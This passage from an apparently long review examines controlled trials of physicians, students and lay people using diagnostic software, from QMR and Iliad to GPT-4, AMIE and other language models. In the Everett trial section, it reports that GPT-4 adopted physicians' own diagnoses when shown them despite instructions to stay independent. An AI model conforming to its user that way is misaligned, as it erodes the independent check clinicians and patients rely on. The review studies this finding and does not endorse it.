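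Comparing the two programs helps to separate these effects. Friedman and colleagues also scored the quality of each list and measured the improvement as an effect size, the average gain divided by the spread of the scores. The effect size was 0.45 for QMR and 0.20 for Iliad. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Both groups took a second look, so that alone can't explain why QMR's users gained more than twice as much. If the two groups were otherwise comparable and Iliad did no harm, at least half of the gain among QMR's users came from the program.

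QMR did better than Iliad with fewer diseases and cruder numbers, so the size of a program's knowledge base and the precision of its probabilities did not determine how much it helped. QMR had tools for refining a list of diagnoses, but the trial does not show that they explain the result. Iliad's users could also browse its disease descriptions and ask it for the next steps in an investigation, so the trial did not compare a physician-directed program with an oracle.

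Students gained more than residents and faculty did, although the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). QMR seems to have helped by supplying knowledge that the user lacked. Miller's view that the intelligent clinician was the most important component of computer-assisted diagnosis might have suggested that the most experienced clinicians would gain the most. Friedman's group suggested that such programs might be useful in teaching, which is reasonable, but Myers had built the knowledge base for practicing physicians, who had less to gain.

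### How QMR's output affected the diagnosis

A trial that compares only the first and second lists can't show why a consultation succeeded or failed. Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, looked at the quality of what QMR displayed. They sent written cases to 108 physicians across the United States, including 67 internists and 35 family physicians, and got usable answers from 107. According to the grant summary on Grantome, they planned to recruit physicians who already used QMR.

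The researchers had three sets of eight cases, which varied in difficulty and in how much useful information QMR could give about them. The grant plan called for half of each physician's cases to have a diagnosis missing from QMR's knowledge base. Physicians mainly used QMR's full case analysis, entering the history, examination and basic laboratory results.

Physicians did better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could give better information. They were also more likely to choose the right diagnosis when QMR displayed it, and Berner and colleagues concluded that the program had reminded them of it. Irrelevant suggestions on the same list did not stop physicians from using the helpful ones. This is somewhat reassuring about QMR's long lists, and it supports the recommendation Berner's group made in 1994.

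The physicians used QMR on every case, so the study can't show how many they would have diagnosed without it. The link between what QMR displayed and what physicians chose could also have come from the physicians' own suspicions. A physician who already suspected the right disease might have entered the findings that pointed to it, and QMR would then have displayed a disease the physician was going to choose anyway.

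### Right answers that physicians passed over

A later study made it possible to check this explanation by recording what each physician thought before using QMR. For *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system* (2003), Berner, Maisiak and colleagues gave 70 internal medicine residents two to four hours of training and two months of online access to QMR. Each resident then diagnosed four difficult written cases, first alone and then using the program however they chose, and could list up to 20 diagnoses. They also saved the last QMR screen they had looked at, so the researchers could see whether it showed the right disease. Eight screens were missing, leaving 272 cases.

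All the diagnoses were in QMR's knowledge base, and a skilled user could get each of them into the program's top 20. If a resident missed one, the resident either failed to get QMR to display it or did not act on it when it appeared.

QMR was more likely to show the right disease near the top of its list for residents who were already considering it than for those who had not thought of it and so most needed a reminder. The two groups most likely got different results because they entered different findings, although better diagnosticians may also have been better at using the program.

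This result suggests a weakness in QMR's design, because a physician who starts with a mistaken idea will use it to direct the program. INTERNIST-1's questions might have led the physician away from that idea, but the study did not test whether a program that asked more questions would have corrected the problem.

The residents were also strongly anchored by the diagnoses they had made before seeing QMR's list, so they could leave the correct diagnosis off their final lists even when QMR had suggested it. Someone who has just chosen an explanation may dismiss a different suggestion as irrelevant, especially when most of the other entries are, as they were on a QMR list. Berner and colleagues mention similar behavior with other kinds of program, including a clinician who repeatedly ignored a computer's warning of a medication overdose.

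When residents did change their diagnoses, the changes were related to whether the right disease was among the first ten on QMR's list. This may partly explain the 117 lost diagnoses in Friedman's trial. Some participants may have had the right diagnosis, not seen it near the top of the program's list, and lost confidence in it. Others may have misread a list that supported their diagnosis.

One way to reduce anchoring is to show the suggestions before the physician has settled on a diagnosis. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, built a prototype that does this for British general practitioners, because earlier research had shown how much an accurate diagnosis depends on the first possibilities that come to mind. Their test also avoided the problem of the second look, because the doctors saw different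 patients with and without the prototype. Thirty-four general practitioners used only their usual record system while seeing six actors playing patients, and on another day saw six different ones with the prototype built into the system. This design requires the two sets of patients to be equally difficult to diagnose.

### Benefit and time

In Friedman's trial, participants gained one net correct diagnosis for about every 17 consultations. If each consultation took ten minutes, that would be almost three hours. Many physicians would think even a small chance of an answer worth ten minutes on a case that has puzzled a hospital team for a week. For routine use, the benefit looks small for the time required, and the average of 17 comes from cases that the researchers had picked for their difficulty.

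Entering the case took most of the time. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, in *Impact of a Computer-Based Diagnostic Decision Support Tool on the Differential Diagnoses*, removed that step by showing 20 residents the list that DXplain had produced. The residents finished three cases in an average of 15.4 minutes, and between 20% and 65% of them improved their list of diagnoses, depending on the case. But DXplain ranked the correct diagnosis first in all three cases, so the trial showed only how residents respond when the program is right, not how often it would mislead them.

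Isabel was quicker still, taking a median of less than two minutes in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*. The share of cases in which the doctor's plan was unsafe fell from 45% to 33%. Isabel prompted doctors to consider the child's final diagnosis in only three of 104 cases, so most of its benefit came from reminding them of diseases they needed to rule out. A trial that counts only correct diagnoses would not measure that benefit.

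Doctors often ignored Isabel, even though it was quick to use. They tried to open it in 8.6% of their assessments and read its advice in 30% of those attempts. In the QMR trials, by contrast, the researchers had participants use the program on every case. The trials measured how much QMR could help someone who had agreed to use it, but not whether doctors would choose to open it, which probably mattered more to whether it was adopted.

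The participants were also better prepared than most of QMR's customers. Friedman's participants worked in teaching hospitals and had just been trained, and Berner's residents had two months to practice. All of them worked from cases in which somebody else had examined the patient and written down the findings. Because the trials involved no live patients, nobody could measure whether a better list of diagnoses led to better treatment, or whether losing a correct one led to harm.

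### The missing comparison

No published trial seems to have compared an oracle version of a program with a physician-directed version of the same program. Such a trial would have been fairly easy to run with QMR, because its full case analysis and its other tools used the same knowledge base. Researchers could have given one group of physicians only the program's ranked diagnoses, and let another group look things up, combine findings and test their own ideas. With the same cases and time limit, any difference in accuracy would have come from the program's design.

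Comparing results across the existing trials is no substitute for a direct test. The residents who saw DXplain's finished lists were more like users of an oracle than the residents who operated QMR were, but the two groups had different programs and cases, and DXplain's answer was always right.

*Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors* offers limited evidence on part of this question, from a trial of a much narrower program. In it, 26 clinicians each worked through eight cases of joint and related diseases in children. Before using the program, they could consult textbooks, articles and the web, but in 28% of cases their list contained neither the right disease nor anything in its category. With the program, this fell to 15%. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, as in Friedman's trial, and emergency physicians gained more than generalists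 and rheumatologists. In cases the clinicians had already got right, their lists became shorter, so the improvement did not come just from naming more diseases.

These clinicians could already look up anything they thought to ask about, which is what QMR's electronic textbook offered. They improved further when a program weighed the evidence for them, although some of the gain may again have come from a second look at the case. The result supports having the program weigh the evidence. It does not show whether the program or the clinician should state the conclusion, because the clinicians made the final decision throughout.

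The physicians in Berner's 1999 study also made the final decisions, but they mainly used the QMR function that most resembled INTERNIST-1, entering a whole case and reading the diagnoses that the program returned. Part of the best evidence that QMR helped physicians therefore comes from a function that its makers had made less central to the design.

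## Controlled trials of people using language models for diagnosis

Trials of physicians using language models are designed much like the QMR trials, but several also have the model diagnose the same cases alone. Researchers can then compare the physician and model together with the physician alone and with the model alone. Friedman's theorem leaves out the comparison with the model alone. In most of the recent trials, physicians did better with a model than without one, but they usually scored a little below the model working alone on the full case. Members of the public were worse at naming a likely illness with a model than without one.

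### Access to a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians in late 2023. All could use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases, taken from the 105 in Berner's 1994 comparison. Nobody had published those cases, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

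For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing where it came from.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 74% |
| Physicians with ordinary sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such studies, points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. If the 2-point estimate is accurate, the physicians gained almost nothing from a program that scored well above them.

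The 92% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 18 answers, three for each of the six cases. The researchers had also refined the wording of their instructions to GPT-4 beforehand, while the physicians had no training in using it, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once.

The scoring may also have favored GPT-4. An answer could earn up to 12 points for the evidence for and against its three diagnoses, but no more than 2 for the final diagnosis. A language model readily writes out all the evidence, while a physician hurrying through six cases may leave out whatever seems obvious. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of a better mark were 1.4 times as high for physicians with GPT-4 as for those without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

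Goh's group suggested that better prompting might have helped, but the trial did not test why physicians gained so little. GPT-4 seems to have helped more with treatment decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cites a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on such decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

### A search engine as the rival

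In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether AMIE, a Google language model trained further on medical material, helped physicians more than the search engines they already have. Twenty internists worked on 302 CPCs from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with two internists reading each case. Both first listed possible diagnoses unaided. Each then revised their own list using search engines and other reference sources, but only one could also use AMIE.

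| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Internists unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Internists with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Internists with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE did more than search to get the right disease onto the list, but hardly more to get it to the top.

Friedman's QMR trial could not separate the effect of the program from that of a second look at the case. The search group in the AMIE trial also helps with this problem, because both groups looked twice. Internists using AMIE added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, while those using search added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. Each group therefore lost 11 or 12% of the diagnoses it had first got right. QMR's and Iliad's users lost 15%, so many of their losses may have come from reconsidering a hard case rather than from what the programs displayed.

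The internists had an advantage over AMIE because they could see the scans and tables in each case report, while AMIE received only the main text. This fit Miller's argument that a physician knows things about the patient that nobody can tell the program. Even so, the internists who used AMIE listed the right disease less often than AMIE did alone.

The way the internists used AMIE may partly explain the result. The researchers had already loaded each case and suggested first asking for the ten most likely diagnoses, with reasons. The internists then asked whatever they liked, averaging about three questions a case. In interviews, several said that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE towards conclusions the evidence did not support. They also tended to keep to their original lists of diagnoses, as Berner's residents had with QMR.

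### Which opinion comes first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's cases and scoring but tried to steer GPT-4 well with a long set of built-in instructions. These required it to analyze the case on its own, set its diagnoses beside the physician's, point out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis.

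Seventy physicians took part. In the model-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read GPT-4's analysis before writing their own answers. In the physician-first group, 43 answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted in the case with their answers, read the response and revised.

| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then GPT-4 | 82% |
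| GPT-4 first, then physician | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

The physician-first group scored 75% before seeing GPT-4's analysis, so its gain afterward includes the effect of reconsidering the case. Reconsidering can't explain why the model-first group scored 10 points above that baseline, because that group answered only once.

The 3-point difference between the two orders may be chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. But the model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant. This is modest evidence for having the program give its output before the physician has settled on an answer, as Kostopoulou's prototype did.

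The scores for the final diagnosis and next steps also bear on the complaint about GPT-4's style. These items carried only 4 of the 19 available points but accounted for about 0.6 of the physician-first group's 1.3-point improvement, so GPT-4 did more than help physicians fill in the evidence columns. In this group, scores on these items rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12.

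Putting the physician first had another drawback, because GPT-4 did not stay independent. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already received them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. This happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's answers. Lopez had found the same tendency in simulations with many other models.

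Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to their design, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both. But their trial also differed in that a member of the research team demonstrated the procedure to each group, and 39% of the physicians used language models at least weekly, compared with 16% in Goh's trial. The confidence intervals for the gains also overlap, so the two trials' results may differ less than their main findings suggest.

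### Does the physician add anything?

The model alone scored highest in all three trials. In August 2026 Medical Economics reported on an essay in *JAMA* that draws a general rule from results like these. Under this rule, a program that consistently beats people working alone also beats people working with the program. If the rule holds, keeping the physician in charge of the diagnosis would make some patients' care worse. epocrates, describing what appears to be the same essay, notes that two of its four authors have commercial interests in AI that treats patients without a physician.

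The trials support the rule only weakly. Everett's physicians scored within a few points of GPT-4, a difference that was not statistically significant. More importantly, the model working alone was given findings that physicians had already gathered and summarized. For this reason, Goh's group say their trial does not justify using a language model without a physician's oversight.

Physicians can also improve a model's answers. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues found that models ranked diagnoses better after receiving the pooled opinions of several physicians. Pooling probably matters because it makes one physician's mistake less likely to dominate, but a ward doctor using a chatbot alone at night has no other physicians' opinions to pool.

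Still, physicians using a language model in these trials did worse than the model alone. This result weakens one assumption in the case for QMR, because Miller and Masarie expected the physician's direction to add knowledge that the program lacked.

### Lists, single answers and explanations

QMR usually gave the physician a list of possible diagnoses to choose from. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a list is the safest form of advice. In this trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or more scans. A control group had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

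| GPT-4's advice | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list gave the same wrong answer in 63 to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound, compared with about 30% or less for the other two formats.

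This result counts against the view that a list leaves the judgement with the physician while a single answer takes it away. That view also shaped the FDA's 2022 guidance. A ranked list with a plausible reason beside each entry may look as though someone has already considered the alternatives. The result supports providing explanations, which physicians ranked as their top demand in Teach and Shortliffe's survey, more than it supports either lists or single answers.

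The evidence is thin, however. The advice in each format was wrong for only four to seven of the 20 cases, and these were not always the same cases across formats. The step-by-step advice was also right more often, which would have helped radiologists whatever its format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

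A list of candidate diagnoses may be enough for rare diseases. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians each attempted five cases of rare blood disease three times. Their scores rose after they saw a model's candidate diagnoses but did not rise significantly again on the third attempt. Specialists started well ahead of the less experienced physicians, but the differences disappeared after everyone used the model. A physician who has not thought of a disease may need only its name, but a radiologist interpreting an ambiguous scan needs a reason to believe or doubt the answer.

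### Wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that directly measured the harm from bad advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how language models work, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each then had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

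| | Sound advice throughout | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 points. Participants did not have to read the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

The average understates the effect of the wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means an average loss of about 28 points over those three. The advice misled the physicians despite their training. Training may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

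It also had no group without GPT-4o, so it can't show whether physicians are better off with a fallible model or with none. That depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that sound advice raises a physician's score by 10 points, and that wrong advice leaves it 28 points below where sound advice would have put it. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

average gain = 10 − 28*e*.

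The physician gains overall if the model is wrong in fewer than about 36% of cases. At the trial's error rate of 50%, the physician would lose 4 points. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why physicians could gain on average in the other trials and still be vulnerable whenever the model was wrong.

### Can physicians learn to steer?

If physicians lose part of a model's advantage by using it badly, training might recover it, and a second trial from Pakistan seems encouraging. LUMS, the Lahore university where the trial's lead researcher works, reports that 58 physicians took part. Those using GPT-4o scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those using conventional resources. This 28-point gain is much larger than the 2-point gain in Goh's trial.

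The preprint *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* states that all participants received AI training before the researchers divided them into groups. The trial therefore measured the effect of GPT-4o on trained physicians' performance and does not establish the effect of the training. The control group also scored only 43%, far below the 74% of Goh's control group, so these physicians had much more room to improve.

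Medical students have gained even more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. Nearly all the students in both groups had used language models before.

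Students had also gained most from QMR and Iliad. These large gains may be due more to how little users know at the start than to how skillfully they question the program. None of these trials tested whether steering can be taught, which would require giving everyone the same model and training only half of them. In Siden's analysis of chat logs, physicians scored about the same whether they pasted in the whole case or asked a short question, which is a reason to expect only modest gains from training.

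Everett's solution was to write the skill into the program's instructions, so that a physician only had to paste in the case. This takes less time than the long tutorials QMR needed. It also returns some control to the designer, who decides in advance what the program will examine and in what order.

### Members of the public

The clearest case of users failing to steer a model involved people without medical training. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults and asked them to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

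Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly.

| | Included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models during conversations with participants | 66% to 73% |
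| Participants' answers after the conversation | less than 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among participants who used a language model. Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

The models named a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they were given the full scenario, mainly because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information, and that the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

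The second, larger loss occurred because participants often failed to pick out the right condition after the model had suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were relevant, so they chose hardly better than by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Miller and Masarie expected the user to be a physician, who would know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to dismiss. Their argument for giving the user control therefore doesn't apply to a patient at home. A program for the public needs to ask about missing symptoms, as a doctor does and as INTERNIST-1 was meant to do.

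The participants were playing patients, and people with real symptoms may describe them more fully or, if frightened, less clearly. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher when tested without users, but think it is unclear whether their users would benefit. Better medical knowledge would help little if a patient never mentioned a key symptom, such as a stiff neck.

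Bean's group also had language models play the part of the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than the human participants did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

### When someone has to gather the findings

Physicians in the trials above started from written cases, which spared them much of the work of diagnosis. In the newest trial, from September 2026, physicians had to do some of that work themselves. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The model answered only what the physician asked and gave examination results only on request.

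In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, a second program processed the conversation as it happened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. The physician could ignore all of it. The program had no access to the written case, so it could use only what came up in the conversation.

| | Unassisted | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
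| Right diagnosis among the physician's top three | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Right diagnosis first | 47.8% | 57.0% |
| Same answer as the assistant when its leading suggestion was wrong | 38.8% | 55.8% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

As the last row shows, physicians who never saw the wrong suggestion still made the same mistake in 39% of those consultations, presumably because the same findings misled them. Spitzer's figures for radiologists who "followed" wrong advice must include some mistakes that the radiologists would have made anyway, so they overstate how many radiologists the advice misled.

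This trial supports a design in which the program processes the whole conversation and helps choose the questions, but leaves the conclusion to the physician. The physicians did not have to decide what to type, which removes one way users lose a program's advantage. But the comparison favored the assistant, because the unassisted physicians could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The patients were also simulated, and Bean's results suggest that conversations with simulated patients are easier than those with real people.

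Google's AMIE does still more of the work. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a version of AMIE interviewed simulated patients by text and prepared a draft for a primary care physician. Its rules barred it from giving the patient any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. The physician then reviewed the draft and decided what to tell the patient. For comparison, two groups of clinicians conducted the same consultations under the same rules, one made up of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care physicians.

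AMIE followed the rules and outperformed both groups, and the supervising physicians strongly preferred its consultations. However, the rules may have handicapped the human clinicians, who ordinarily explain and advise during a consultation. Typing to a patient is also closer to a language model's usual work than to a clinician's.

AMIE with a supervising physician falls between the Greek Oracle model and a program used as a tool. AMIE chooses the questions and combines the evidence, as INTERNIST-1 did, and the physician states the conclusion, as with QMR. The physician can reject AMIE's diagnosis or ask for more information, but relies on an account of a patient nobody has examined.
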